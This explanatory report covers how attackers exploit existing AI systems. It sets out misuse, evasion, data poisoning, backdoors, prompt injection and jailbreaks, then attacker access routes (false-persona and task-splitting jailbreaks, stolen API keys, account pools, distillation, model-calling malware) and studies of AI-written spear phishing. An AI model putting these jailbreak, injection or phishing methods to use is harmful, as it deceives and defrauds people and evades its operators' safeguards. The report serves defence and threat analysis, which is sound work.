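# Attacks That Use Existing AI Systems: Misuse, Adversarial Inputs and Data Poisoning

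## Three ways to exploit an AI system that already exists

Many attacks that involve artificial intelligence (AI) exploit a system that somebody else built and runs. A fraudster may have a chatbot write a convincing fake letter from a bank. A spammer may reword a message until it gets through a spam filter. A shop owner may buy a few hundred fake reviews so that a recommendation system shows the shop's products to more people. People used the last two methods long before modern chatbots, and versions of them now work on language models and automated assistants too.

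### Models, training and inference

Nearly all current AI uses machine learning, in which a program gets better at a task by processing examples. The resulting program is called a model, and its behaviour depends on numbers, called parameters, that it has learned from data. To build a spam filter, for example, a developer collects many old messages and labels each one as spam or not spam. During training, an algorithm repeatedly adjusts the parameters to bring the model's answers closer to the labels. The developer then runs the finished model on new mail, a stage called inference. A spam filter is a classifier, meaning a model that sorts inputs into categories. Andrew Patel's *Adversarial Attacks Against AI* (2019) counts classifiers among the most common machine-learning systems, used for tasks such as malware detection, credit risk analysis and object recognition in self-driving cars.

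Suppose a toy spam filter knows only four words and has learned one number for each: 3 for "prize", 2 for "transfer", −2 for "meeting" and −2 for "agenda". It adds up the numbers for the words in a message and sends the message to the junk folder if the total is more than 2. A message containing "prize" and "transfer" totals 5, so it goes to junk. Real filters have far more of these learned numbers, called parameters, and people can seldom tell what any single one means, but together they also determine the boundary between spam and everything else.

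A large language model (LLM) is trained on very large amounts of text and produces text in reply to text. Developers usually train it first to predict what comes next in text from the internet, and then on smaller sets of good answers and human ratings, partly so that it refuses harmful requests. A company that wants a chatbot for its customers usually takes an existing LLM and places its own instructions, called the system prompt, before whatever the customer types. The model receives both as a single stream of text. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a classification of attacks published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), traces many of the security problems of LLM applications to this lack of separate channels for instructions and data.

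An AI agent is an LLM connected to tools it can use to act, such as a browser or an email account. Software runs the model in a loop in which the model's output selects an action, the software carries it out, and the result becomes part of the model's next input. An attacker who tricks a chatbot can make it produce bad text, but one who tricks an agent can also make it take actions, such as sending an email.

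### A forecast in 2018 and a claim in 2019

*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2018) was one of the early broad surveys of the subject. It has 26 authors, draws on a workshop held in Oxford in February 2017, and covers any case in which a person or organisation deploys AI, or compromises an AI system, to undermine somebody else's security. The report is a forecast, limited to technology that already existed or seemed plausible within five years, and much of it concerns the cost of attacks. Spear phishing, the sending of a fraudulent message tailored to one recipient, takes skilled labour, so criminals have had to choose between a few good messages and many poor ones. Software that does the tailoring eases that choice, which lets more people attack more targets, more often. The report also anticipates attacks that would be impractical for humans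 alone, such as directing a swarm of thousands of micro-drones, and attacks on the weak points of AI systems that defenders have installed.

A year later, the EU-funded project SHERPA examined what attackers were doing. Its eleven partner organisations studied the effects of AI and big data on ethics and human rights, and its technical partner was the Finnish security company F-Secure, where Patel worked. SHERPA's *Security Issues, Dangers and Implications of Smart Information Systems* covered flawed models, malicious uses of machine learning, attacks on models, and defences against those attacks. F-Secure's *If AI could feel, it would fear cyber attacks from people* (2019) announced the main finding, that attackers had access to machine-learning techniques but put most of their effort into manipulating existing AI systems instead of creating new attacks with machine learning. Help Net Security's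 *How can attackers abuse artificial intelligence?* reported that the researchers found no definitive proof that anyone was using AI to power cyberattacks. In Computer Weekly's *Attacks against AI systems are a growing concern*, Mikko Hypponen, F-Secure's chief research officer, said that no criminal groups appeared to be using AI for cyberattacks, despite the claims of some security vendors, though he thought they soon would.

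The evidence for the two halves of this claim is uneven. For the manipulation of existing systems, Patel pointed to a market of cheap services, found through a simple web search, that would inflate app-store ratings, restaurant scores and follower counts, or manipulate a search engine's suggestions. Much of this trade uses Sybil attacks, in which one party operates many fake accounts to distort the data a system relies on. Patel inferred from the number and price of the services that their use was probably widespread. But Patel had heard of no attacks outside research that used altered inputs to fool a classifier, and called such attacks purely academic. So when the SHERPA researchers wrote that attackers mostly manipulated existing AI, they were in practice referring almost entirely to fake engagement on public platforms.

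The other half of the claim, that attackers were not building machine-learning attacks, rests on a lack of evidence. F-Secure's *Malicious use of AI*, which consists of extracts from the SHERPA study, labels its conclusion that malicious actors made little use of machine learning as speculation, because it is almost impossible to watch them at work. Fake reviews are public but the software on a criminal gang's servers is not, so nobody can confidently say which is more common from what has been observed. The extracts do contain some circumstantial support for the conclusion. The security company ESET had argued in February 2019 that the operators of the Emotet malware must be using machine learning, because different infected computers received different malicious files, but F-Secure thought hand-written rules were more likely. Spammers had little reason to use machine learning, since most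 were still sending one identical message to thousands of mailboxes.

The position had shifted a few years later. *The security threat of AI enabled cyberattacks* (Aksela, Marchal and colleagues, 2022), a report Patel co-wrote for Finland's National Cyber Security Centre, cites press coverage of a bank fraud in which thieves used a faked voice to steal millions. Global Security Mag quoted Patel as accepting that attackers had used AI-generated content to manipulate people, while AI that directs a campaign or controls malware had not yet appeared in real attacks. Both statements are now too old to show what attackers do with current models.

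The SHERPA researchers' comparison also has a gap. They compared manipulating other people's AI with creating new attacks that use machine learning, and in 2019 those two categories covered most cases. OpenAI had just declined to release the full version of its text generator GPT-2 for fear of misuse, so an attacker who wanted fluent machine-written text might well have had to build something. Today the same attacker can use a chatbot without manipulating or building anything, which fits neither category. The broader claim that attackers seldom need an AI system of their own holds up better than the original wording.

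### Output, input and training data

A workable way to sort the attacks is to ask what the attacker touches.

In misuse, the attacker exploits only the model's output, and the model itself works normally. For example, a fraudster asks for a letter that appears to come from a bank, the model writes a good one, and the harm begins when somebody receives it. The victim usually has no connection to the system and may never have used a chatbot. The operator may not notice the misuse, since a request for a polite payment reminder looks the same whoever sends it. Fake news written to order works the same way, except that the victims are readers in general.

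An adversarial input is one designed to make a model err or act against its operator's intent. Against a classifier, this attack is called evasion, and the attacker alters the input so that the model puts it in the wrong category. In the toy filter, the spammer adds "meeting" and "agenda" to the message, which lowers its total from 5 to 1 and gets it into the inbox. The filter's parameters don't change, and it will judge the next ordinary message correctly. The victims are the operator and whoever depends on the filter, here the owner of the mailbox.

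The equivalent for an LLM is prompt injection, text that the model treats as an instruction even though its operator did not intend it to. The injection is indirect when the text is in a page, email or file that the LLM reads. For example, if an assistant summarises a person's email, a stranger can send that person a message telling the assistant to forward their other email elsewhere. Vassilev and colleagues point out that in many such cases the person harmed is the system's user, who has typed nothing unusual and may see nothing wrong on the screen.

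Data poisoning means changing what a model learns by planting or altering its training data. Suppose the spammer controls some mailboxes, fills them with harmless messages that mention a prize, and marks every one as legitimate. When the model is next trained, the number for "prize" drops from 3 to −1. The original message, unchanged, now totals 1 and gets through. So does a similar message from any other spammer, to any user, until the developer notices and retrains. The attack harms the operator and everyone who relies on the model, including people the attacker has never thought about. According to Vassilev and colleagues, the first poisoning attacks were on security software, in 2006 on programs that learned to recognise computer worms and in 2008 on spam filters.

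Poisoning can also plant a backdoor, which is behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger the attacker has chosen. The attacker has to alter both the training data and the input, and a developer who tests the model without the trigger will see it perform normally.

*Artificial Intelligence Crime* (2022), a review article, divides the subject differently. It separates malicious abuse of AI, which exploits the weaknesses of models, from malicious use, which includes social engineering, fake news, hacking and autonomous weapons. This distinction is sensible, but it groups evasion with poisoning, and the two need different defences. An operator has to deal with a doctored input when it arrives, whereas the data has to be checked for poison before training starts, perhaps months earlier and in another company.

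### How the division fits NIST's taxonomy

The NIST taxonomy is the closest thing the field has to a common vocabulary. It classifies attacks by several criteria, including the type of system, the attacker's goal, and what the attacker controls. The system may be predictive AI, which includes classifiers, or generative AI, which includes LLMs. An attacker may aim to force a system to produce what the attacker wants (an integrity violation), stop other people from getting timely and reliable service (an availability breakdown), or extract information the attacker should not have (a privacy compromise). For generative AI, the taxonomy adds misuse, which means getting around the technical restrictions an owner has placed on a system. The attacker may control training data, the queries sent to the model, outside documents that it reads, or the model itself.

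Classifying attacks by what the attacker controls roughly matches the distinction between adversarial inputs and data poisoning. An attacker who controls the training data can poison it, and one who controls queries or outside documents can use evasion or prompt injection. Control of the model itself has no exact counterpart in the three categories. An attacker may tamper with a model's parameters and then offer it for others to download, which NIST calls model poisoning. For the victim, this resembles data poisoning because the fault remains in the model wherever it is copied.

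Of the three types of attack, misuse matches NIST's taxonomy least closely. NIST's category covers only cases where someone gets around a restriction. If a fraudster asks a model for a fake bank letter and it complies without any refusal, the taxonomy doesn't cover the case, however much money the letter brings in. It leaves out much everyday AI-assisted fraud for the same reason.

The SHERPA study and NIST also use the words "integrity" and "availability" differently. In Patel's account, an integrity attack is any attack that tampers with training data, and an availability attack alters an input so that the model can no longer give the correct verdict. NIST uses both words for what the attacker achieves, whatever the method. The two schemes can therefore give the same incident opposite labels, as some of these examples show.

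| Example | Vassilev and colleagues | Patel |
|---|---|---|
| A chatbot writes a phishing email on request, without refusing | No entry | No class |
| A user gets a chatbot to write malware that it should refuse to write | Direct prompting attack; misuse | No class |
| Stickers on a road sign cause a car to misread it | Evasion; integrity | Availability |
| An email carries hidden instructions to an assistant that reads it | Indirect prompt injection; integrity, privacy or availability | No class |
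| False training data lets one sender's spam through | Targeted poisoning; integrity | Integrity |
| False training data makes a fraud detector useless to everyone | Data poisoning; availability | Integrity |
| Somebody copies a model by querying it | Model extraction; privacy | Replication |
| Somebody finds out whether a patient's record was in the training data | Membership inference; privacy | Confidentiality |

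### Cases on the boundary

A jailbreak is a user's own prompt that gets a model to give help it was trained to refuse. The attacker manipulates the input, and the model malfunctions, since it acts against its operator's intent. But the harm comes from the output, which the user takes and uses against other people. Vassilev and colleagues therefore record the method and the goal separately, classing a jailbreak as a direct prompting attack used for misuse. This seems right, and the distinction matters in practice because an operator can respond to a jailbreak with further training or a filter for suspicious prompts, but neither helps much against a request that looks innocent.

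A false web page can act as an input or as training data. Suppose a page wrongly reports a company's bankruptcy. If a chatbot fetches the page while answering a question, the page is an input, and once somebody takes it down, the next answer can be correct. If a developer collects the page into a training set, it is poison, and taking it down does not undo any effect it had on the model's parameters. The usual vocabulary blurs this distinction. Many chatbots look up documents in a store of texts before they reply, a design called retrieval-augmented generation, and researchers speak of "knowledge base poisoning" when an attacker plants a document in that store. NIST nevertheless lists this attack under indirect prompt injection, because the model reads the document at inference and its parameters do not change.

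Adversarial inputs and data poisoning are even harder to tell apart in systems that keep learning, because an input such as a click on a recommended video may later become training data. This is why Patel classes Sybil attacks on recommendation systems as attacks on what the model learns, even though each fake account only watches and clicks.

An intruder who steals an administrator's password and sets the spam filter to accept all mail from one address has committed an ordinary break-in. The same theft would have worked on a filter made of hand-written rules. NIST's taxonomy covers attacks that exploit the statistical, data-based nature of machine learning and leaves attacks on the surrounding platform to conventional cybersecurity. One kind of attack can lead to the other. An intruder may use the stolen password to alter the training data, which is poisoning. Conversely, a prompt that makes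 an agent send the attacker's commands to a company's database starts as an input attack and ends as a break-in.

Model theft and the extraction of private data fall outside this division because the attacker wants to learn something from the model and need not change its behaviour. In model theft, the attacker sends many queries, records the answers and trains a substitute on them. In the extraction of private data, the attacker works out what was in the training set. Patel's example is a blackmailer who learns from an online medical system that a politician has hidden a long illness. Theft matters to the other attacks mainly as preparation. An attacker who can only send queries has to work black-box, without knowledge of the model's internals. With a substitute, the same attacker can work white-box, examining every parameter while searching for inputs that cause an error. Patel notes that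 inputs found this way often work on the original too.

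## How attackers get a capable model without training one

Training a strong language model takes specialist staff, an enormous collection of text and a great deal of time on expensive chips, but opening an account with a company that has already trained one takes a few minutes. Even paying for access can strain an attacker's budget. Help Net Security's *Threat actors are giving AI agents a bigger role in cyberattacks* (2026) quotes Google Threat Intelligence Group, the part of Google that tracks hackers, calling the cost of premium model access and computing power "one of the primary barriers" for attackers. A gang that struggles to pay for subscriptions and rented chips could not afford to train its own model.

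Organisations that can train their own models also copy other companies' models through distillation, the form of model theft described earlier, on an industrial scale. In its September threat report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), Anthropic accuses the Chinese technology firm Alibaba of harvesting more than 151 million exchanges with Claude models between May and July 2026. At the peak, nearly 3 million exchanges a day came through more than 3,500 fraudulent accounts. The two companies are competitors and the attribution is Anthropic's own, but Google describes similar campaigns against its models, some with over 100 million prompts, according to Mitchell (2026) in *Google warns of AI-powered cyberattacks in live ops*. If a firm with its own chips and researchers copies models this way, a fraud gang has even less reason to train one from scratch.

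### Accounts opened under a false pretext

The simplest way is to sign up for an existing AI service and ask it for help. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (May 2026) lists research and troubleshooting as attackers' most common uses of language models, much as they are for other users. Attackers also use models to draft lures and translate messages. Requests to fix a bug or polish a letter rarely contain anything a model would refuse.

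For the rest, the attacker needs a jailbreak. A model learns to refuse from examples during training and has to judge each new request from the text in front of it, so the attacker supplies misleading text. One common method is a false persona, in which the user poses as a security professional or tells the model to act as one. Google's researchers saw a group they call UNC2814 do this to get help finding flaws in routers. The pretext is plausible because real security testers ask the same questions, and the model can't check credentials. Another method is to split a harmful project into pieces that each look harmless.

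Jailbreaks often fail. The February 2026 edition of the *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* describes a China-based group that used Gemini, Google's model, several days a week to fix code and do research. When the group tried to build tools that broke Google's rules, Gemini did not comply.

An ordinary account gives the provider its best view of an attacker, since the provider holds the conversations, the payment details and the connection records. Some attackers are careless with this. KJZZ's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026) tells of Russian operators who mostly used ChatGPT to write progress reports for their superiors, and so gave OpenAI an account of their own campaign. (They also took credit for things they had not done.)

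However, a provider sees only what happens on its own platform. It doesn't see who receives a letter its model wrote, or whether the code its model wrote ever runs. Attackers also divide their work between companies. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes a probably Russian group that had ChatGPT write prompts that seemed intended for other companies' video models. Those companies presumably saw only a request for a video.

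*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) shows most clearly what attackers do with these accounts. It analyzes 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. Of these, 560 used Claude to develop malware, while only 54 used it for lateral movement, which means spreading between machines inside a network they had already broken into. Guru, Moix and Klein also scored each account for risk, and the share at medium risk or above rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second. That rise deserves some caution because the sample contains only accounts that Anthropic caught and knew enough about to classify, Claude graded part of the score, and the researchers accept that better detection may explain some of the increase.

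### Trial accounts in bulk

Attackers can exploit a provider's free credit or trial months by repeatedly opening new accounts. Google's researchers found a China-linked group trying out a public script that registers premium accounts and cancels them at once, handling the picture puzzles and text-message codes meant to block bots. Another group used software that pools accounts from several providers behind a single connection. Both are Sybil attacks that use fake accounts to obtain service rather than to distort data.

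Pooled accounts are hard to detect because each carries little traffic and none looks unusual alone. The provider has to look for what the accounts share, such as network addresses belonging to a known pooling service. Banning accounts one by one achieves little, and even when Anthropic banned a pool of nearly 5,000 accounts that it had traced to Alibaba, the traffic quickly moved to a second pool. Anthropic now tries to trace such accounts to the organisation behind them and ban them together. It can also require proof of identity from accounts that show signs of resale or of use from a country it does not serve.

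### Stolen keys and resale

Software that uses a commercial model sends an API key, a secret string of characters that the provider uses to identify which customer to bill. Developers often leave these keys in public code, phone apps and chatbots, where attackers search for them. An attacker who steals a key can sell it or use the model at the owner's expense, and the activity is attributed to the owner.

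Anthropic found that a lone French-speaking activist ran a month-long hacking campaign in spring 2026 against European political parties, media outlets and think tanks, using stolen keys throughout. The activist got inside at least 14 of 42 targets. In a separate case, data thieves linked to the ShinyHunters extortion group took a victim's key and used it for about three weeks to attack other organisations.

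When an attacker uses a stolen key, the provider sees requests from a paying customer in good standing. The French activist rotated among the keys so that the traffic blended in with the owners'. The provider can cancel a key immediately once somebody notices the theft, but it can't simply ban the customer, who is a victim. Anthropic says the thieves took the keys from its customers' systems and never got into its own.

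AI accounts are resold on busy underground markets, where average prices more than doubled during 2026, according to Google's figures in Mitchell's article. Google attributes this to demand, though prices would also rise if providers were getting better at shutting stolen accounts down. Buyers also risk being defrauded. One group that Anthropic investigated sold cheap access to Claude, but secretly sent its customers' requests to a different model and stole their Anthropic logins.

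### "Criminal" chatbots

Underground forums also advertise chatbots that supposedly have no rules. The best-documented example is Xanthorox, which its sellers described as a custom, privately hosted AI for writing malware, ransomware and phishing messages. Google Threat Intelligence Group found that it had no custom model and was a set of open-source programs connected to several commercial AI products, including Gemini. The researchers concluded that attackers "struggle to develop custom models" and use mature ones instead.

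So the buyer of such a service is paying for a jailbroken or disguised connection to a product that anyone can use. All the service's customers reach the model through the seller's accounts, so the model's provider can cut them off together. Google did this with Gemini when it disabled every Xanthorox account and project that it could identify. But the provider can't see who the customers are, and the seller can come back with new keys or switch to another company's model.

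One investigation doesn't prove that every criminal chatbot is a shell around an existing model. But a product's label is poor evidence that somebody has trained a criminal model, including when the press reports on an "evil" chatbot.

### Downloaded models

Some developers publish their models' parameters, also called weights, for anyone to download. An attacker with suitable hardware can run such a model without an account that could be banned, and without leaving a record of the conversations outside the attacker's own machines.

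Attackers need hardware to run a model, and they steal that too. ITPro's *We can assume that all threat actors are using AI* describes a China-linked group that ran a local model on cloud machines it had broken into while attacking US medical facilities. The model's developer could not see this activity. Only the cloud provider, or the victim checking its bill, had a chance of noticing.

Instead of downloading an open model, many people use one hosted by a third party, which can monitor use and intervene as a commercial provider would. Intezer's *How attackers are gaining access to LLM inference* gives the example of LameHug, data-stealing malware that calls one of Alibaba's open Qwen models through the hosting company Hugging Face, whose free tier needs no credit card.

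### Malware that calls a model while it runs

LameHug is one of a small number of malicious programs that contact an AI model while running on the victim's machine. With most AI-assisted malware, attackers use a model only to develop the program, before it reaches the victim.

HONESTCUE, which Google Threat Intelligence Group first observed in September 2025, is a downloader, a program that fetches and starts other malware. It gets part of its code by sending Gemini a fixed request for a short program, then compiles and runs the returned source code in memory. This stage leaves nothing on the disk for antivirus software to find. The request looks harmless because plenty of ordinary software downloads and opens files, so a misuse filter that examines only the request has little evidence of misuse. Google's researchers thought HONESTCUE was probably the work of one person or a small group with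 modest skills and was still being tested.

PROMPTSPY, an Android program that the security company ESET discovered, leaves more decisions to the model. It sends Gemini a text description of the phone's screen and a goal. Gemini returns an action and a position on the screen, and PROMPTSPY performs the tap or swipe. ESET first saw PROMPTSPY use this method to keep itself in the phone's list of recent apps. The goal is not part of the fixed prompt, so Google Threat Intelligence Group judged in its May analysis that the attackers had designed PROMPTSPY for other goals as well. The attackers may have used a model because phones differ in layout and a script with fixed positions would break on many of them.

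Finland's 2022 report found no real attacks in which AI controlled malware. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (November 2025) reported that attackers were using AI-enabled malware in active operations. HONESTCUE and PROMPTSPY use Google's models, so their AI features stop working without a valid API key and an internet connection. PROMPTSPY's developers planned for this by making the key replaceable remotely. Google disabled the accounts and other assets connected with PROMPTSPY, and in May 2026 it knew of no app on its store that contained the malware.

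### What attackers have built for themselves

The second half of SHERPA's 2019 claim, that attackers were not creating attacks with machine learning, is out of date. They now create many such attacks, and nearly all known examples are software built around someone else's model.

In October 2025 OpenAI said that attackers were fitting AI into their old routines "rather than building new workflows around AI". Some attackers have since built such workflows. A Russian-speaking espionage group, which Anthropic links to the one known as Midnight Blizzard, set up agents to check whether security products had detected its malware. If they had, the agents rewrote the malware and tested it again until nothing detected it. In the second quarter of 2026, a criminal used an AI coding chatbot to plan, build and run a campaign that stole thousands of passwords and keys in less than six hours. According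 to ITPro, the attacker contributed a simple prompt and some files of instructions, which took no model training and little programming.

In September, Help Net Security reported that Google had not yet seen fully autonomous attack pipelines used against real targets. In November, Hindustan Times reported in *Threat actors using AI to mount cyberattacks, often without human help* that Google's researchers had identified a framework that analysed and exploited flaws without human involvement, and had linked it to activity against French websites. John Hultquist, the group's chief analyst, added that attackers were still mostly going after known, unfixed flaws, but much faster.

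In May 2026 Google Threat Intelligence Group reported, for the first time, a zero-day exploit that it believed an attacker had developed with AI. A zero-day is a flaw that the software's maker does not know about. Criminals planned to use the exploit on a large scale. It was a Python script that bypassed two-factor authentication, the extra code at login, in a popular open-source tool for managing computer systems, though the attacker needed a valid password first. The developer had written in an exception that contradicted the rule the code was supposed to enforce. Conventional scanners can miss this sort of logic error because they look for crashes and unsafe handling of data, but a language model can read the code and detect the contradiction. Google worked with the maker to fix the flaw and thinks it may have stopped the attack.

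Google's evidence for AI involvement is the script, which had a textbook layout, many explanatory comments and an invented severity score. This is good evidence that a model wrote the script but weaker evidence that a model found the flaw, since a person could have found it and had a model write the exploit. Google has high confidence that a model did both. Its researchers don't believe the model was Gemini and didn't name another. Nothing suggests that the criminals had trained the model.

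Anthropic has since described a more systematic effort by Chinese-speaking operators, two of them undergraduates. They had Claude examine the software of network devices around the clock, guess at flaws and test those guesses on copies in a lab. One workflow produced more than a dozen possible zero-days in a month.

The claim that attackers seldom need a model of their own still holds, but it has the same weakness it had in 2019. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic mostly observe people who use their products, so a group that trained a small model on its own machines, or adapted a downloaded one, would be largely invisible to them. Google's work on underground forums and on break-ins at other companies fills part of the gap, and Google found Xanthorox through that work.

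### What providers can do, and where it stops

Providers' basic response is to close accounts. According to OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025), the company disrupted and reported more than 40 networks between February 2024 and October 2025. In August 2026 it also blocked new registrations by a Cambodian scam operation whose accounts it had banned, as TechRadar's *OpenAI says it stopped an Asian scam campaign hijacking ChatGPT* reported. Bans come after the misuse, so providers also run classifiers that try to recognise misuse as it happens. On its most capable models, Anthropic blocks requests for things like ransomware outright, Guru and colleagues explain. It sends riskier requests that a defender might also make through a programme that verifies security professionals, so defenders have to prove who they are before they can do their jobs.

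Some evidence suggests that the filters work but push attackers to other models. Zhipu, a Chinese AI company, tried to extract hacking skills from Anthropic's Fable model and gave up because the safeguards spoiled the results. According to Anthropic, Zhipu's staff then switched to the older Claude Opus 4.6 and another American company's leading model because they thought those had weaker protections. One provider's strict safeguards therefore don't stop an attacker from using a more lenient provider whose model is good enough for the job.

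Providers can also withhold a model from the general public, as Anthropic does with its Mythos models. A Russian-speaking criminal tried more than a dozen ways to reach an unreleased Claude model, and all of them failed. Only one case of misuse in Anthropic's September report, a distillation campaign, involved Fable or Mythos. That is encouraging, but the report covers December 2025 to August 2026 and Fable came out partway through, so attackers had less time to try it.

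None of these controls works once a developer publishes a model's weights. The developer can't take back downloaded copies, and whoever runs the model can leave out any filter that came with it. The developer's remaining option is to shape the model before release, for example by leaving material about cyberattacks out of its training data.

Anthropic's distillation research suggests that a model trained on a stronger model's answers can gain dangerous abilities in hacking or biology even when few of the answers concern those subjects. Anyone who has downloaded a model's weights can also train it further on subjects the developer left out of its training.

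## Phishing written and targeted by AI

Phishing is fraud in which the sender of a message poses as somebody the recipient trusts in order to get a password, a payment or a click on a harmful link. Mass phishing costs almost nothing per message, but hardly anybody believes it. Spear phishing, which tailors the message to its target, convinces far more people but has required skilled labour for each target. Language models can now do most of that work for a few cents.

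### What a message costs and what it earns

The expected profit from one message is

p × G − c

where p is the chance of a payout, G is the attacker's gain if there is one, and c is the cost of researching, writing and sending the message. The message is worth sending if the result is above zero, which means that G has to be larger than c divided by p.

Suppose that half of all recipients click and that 1% of those who click lose money. Then p is 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.005, or one payout for every 200 messages. If each message takes $15 of somebody's time, 200 messages cost $3,000, and the attack is profitable only if the payout G exceeds $3,000. If a model does the same job for $0.05 a message, G only has to exceed $10. These percentages are invented for illustration, but for any given p the threshold falls in proportion to the cost, here by a factor of 300. The lower cost makes tailored messages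 worth sending to almost anyone with a bank account, rather than only to company accountants and rich people.

The formula leaves out the work that comes after a click or a reply. Some frauds need weeks of conversation with each victim, and the cost of that labour must be subtracted from G. So AI can make phishing cheaper at several stages: research on the target, writing, translation, follow-up conversation and phone calls. The evidence is much better for research and writing than for the other stages.

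### The experiment behind the 54% figure

The most often quoted numbers come from Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2024), *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*. They recruited 101 people through flyers and mailing lists around universities, offering a $5 gift card. Participants gave their affiliation and field of work and agreed to receive "targeted marketing emails". The researchers did not tell them that the emails would be phishing or that their clicks would be recorded.

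The researchers randomly split the participants into four groups of about 25. The control group got an ordinary spam email, toned down until email programs stopped blocking it. The second group got an email written by human phishing experts. For the third, an agent running on GPT-4o searched the web for each person and compiled a profile, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote an email from the profile, with no human involved. The last group got emails made the same way, except that a person could correct them before they were sent.

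In the control group, 12% of recipients clicked the link. The click rate was 54% for emails written by human experts, 54% for fully automated emails, and 56% for AI emails corrected by humans. The software's profiles of the targets were accurate and useful in 88% of cases, and in 4% it had researched the wrong person. The researchers also did the job by hand for four targets, which took about 23 minutes of research and 10 minutes of writing per person. The automated version cost about four cents per email.

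This was a clear advance on the results of *Devising and Detecting Phishing Emails Using Large Language Models* (2024), an earlier study with 112 participants. In that study, GPT-4's emails had click rates of 30–44%, compared with 69–79% for emails that people wrote using an expert method.

Still, the claim that AI matches human experts needs some care, because with groups this small, the true rates for humans and AI could differ by 20 points without the trial showing it. Everyone in the human-written email group also received the same text, an invitation to join interdisciplinary research projects. So the AI's individually tailored emails did as well as one good email aimed at students and researchers in general. Heiding and colleagues point out that a single text would probably do worse with a more mixed audience.

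Their estimate of profits uses a more detailed version of the formula above, with an industry figure of $136 for G. Nobody had a credible estimate of how many clicks lead to a loss, so they used the rate at which visitors to legitimate websites become customers, which has a median of 2.35% and ranges from 0.6% to 7.9%. At the median, an AI email brings in about 0.54 × 0.0235 × $136 = $1.73 and requires five cents in fees and a minute of somebody's time. A phisher using AI would therefore make about $66 an hour more than the average American wage, while a human expert who spends half an hour on each email would make $31 an hour less than that wage. At the lowest rate, even the phisher using AI would make less than the average American wage.

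The model assumes that a human spends half an hour on each email, but in the experiment the experts wrote one email for the whole group. Spread over 25 recipients, the half hour comes to 1.2 minutes each, and on the same assumptions the human email then earns about as much per recipient as the AI one. AI's advantage therefore depends on the recipients being too varied for one email to suit them all. Heiding and colleagues also estimate that the software costs $16,120 to build. At Russian wages and the median rate, an attacker would need to email about 10,000 people to earn that back, and about 54,000 at the lowest rate. The claim that AI makes phishing up to 50 times more profitable is this model's estimate for large audiences, and nobody has observed it in real criminals' accounts.

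The experiment also measured only clicks, and a click may not lead to a loss. Someone who clicks may close the page or type in a password that is useless without a second code. The click rates are the same in the journal version of the study, *Evaluating large language models' ability to automate spear phishing* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2026).

Microsoft (2025) repeated the comparison in its annual Digital Defense Report, which gives click rates of 54% for AI-automated phishing emails and 12% for "standard attempts". Both rates, and the fiftyfold increase in profit, come from the 2024 paper by Heiding and colleagues, which the report cites in an endnote. In a shorter summary, Microsoft put the 54% beside a statistic from its own monitoring of 15.9 billion attempts to create accounts, so a reader could easily mistake the 54% for the rate at which people around the world click on AI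 phishing. It describes about 26 people recruited around universities, 14 of whom clicked.

### A trial with 7,741 employees

The best evidence on tailored phishing at scale is from *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models* (Czybik, Kouam and colleagues, 2026), which tested 7,741 employees of the Technical University of Braunschweig in Germany as part of the university's regular security training. The software started with only an email address. It searched the web for the address and read the first five results. Small open models then wrote a profile, picked a plausible sender and composed the email.

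Only 4,010 of the employees had public information linked to their address, so only they could receive tailored emails. The software generated emails for 3,310 of them. A senior researcher wrote to another 100 by hand, spending five minutes researching and two minutes writing each email. Everyone else got a generic email, either a password-reset message based on earlier training exercises or a survey invitation written by GPT-4o.

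| Email | Delivered | Clicks | Click rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generic, written by a person | 1,918 | 79 | 4.1% |
| Generic, written by AI | 1,735 | 65 | 3.7% |
| Tailored by AI | 3,177 | 330 | 10.4% |
| Tailored by a person | 99 | 24 | 24.2% |

Czybik and colleagues give a click rate of 10.0% for the AI-tailored emails because, for those emails only, they divided by the number sent. Either way, they conclude that AI tailoring nearly triples the click rate.

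That probably overstates the benefit of tailoring. Most of the generic emails went to people with no public information, some of whose accounts may have been dormant. As a check, the researchers also sent generic emails to 600 people who did have a web presence, and between 3.3% and 7.6% of them clicked, depending on the email and the subgroup. Tailoring still helped, but for some of these people it perhaps less than doubled the click rate. The subgroups were small, so these estimates are imprecise.

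The human-written emails did more than twice as well as the AI ones, which seems to contradict the 2024 result. One difference is that the human in Braunschweig tailored every email individually. Another is that Czybik and colleagues used small models that they could run on their own hardware, partly for privacy and partly because an attacker who wants to leave no records might do the same. When they tried ChatGPT on a few volunteers, it produced better profiles. They regard 10% as a lower bound, which seems right, since the leading models of late 2026 are far stronger than anything in the trial.

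The software also did worse with the longest profiles, where about 6% of people clicked, compared with about 12% for short or medium-length profiles. When given a lot of material, the models paraphrased it and drifted off topic, so each email contained fewer concrete details about the person. People with large public profiles may also be warier of phishing.

Even so, the AI-written emails cost less than three cents each, or about $120 in total, while a human-written one cost about $4 for seven minutes of work at the average American wage. If 1% of clickers lose money, as in the example above, the human-written emails are profitable only when G exceeds about $1,700, and the AI-written ones when it exceeds $30. The researcher needed nearly 12 hours to produce emails that got 24 clicks. In the same time, the software could write about 930 emails on one graphics card, which would get more than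 90 clicks at the rate in the trial.

In the 2024 study, where 54% of people clicked, participants had signed up for marketing emails and had told the researchers what they worked on. In Braunschweig, where 10% clicked, staff had received a warning and training material a week before the first phishing email. Click rates depend heavily on such conditions, so a rate from one trial is a poor guide to how often other people would click. Comparisons between groups in the same trial are more useful.

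Earlier trials with employees tested AI-written emails that were not tailored to each recipient. *Lateral Phishing With Large Language Models* (2024) reports a trial with about 9,000 university employees in which AI-written emails could match human-written ones. Czybik and colleagues also describe a trial by Weinz and colleagues with 36,699 participants at several organisations. More than 30% of recipients clicked at some smaller companies, and AI-written messages sometimes beat traditional ones. Together with the two generic rows in the table, these results suggest that attackers gain little from fluent writing over a decent human template, and more from cheap research on each target.

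### Older people

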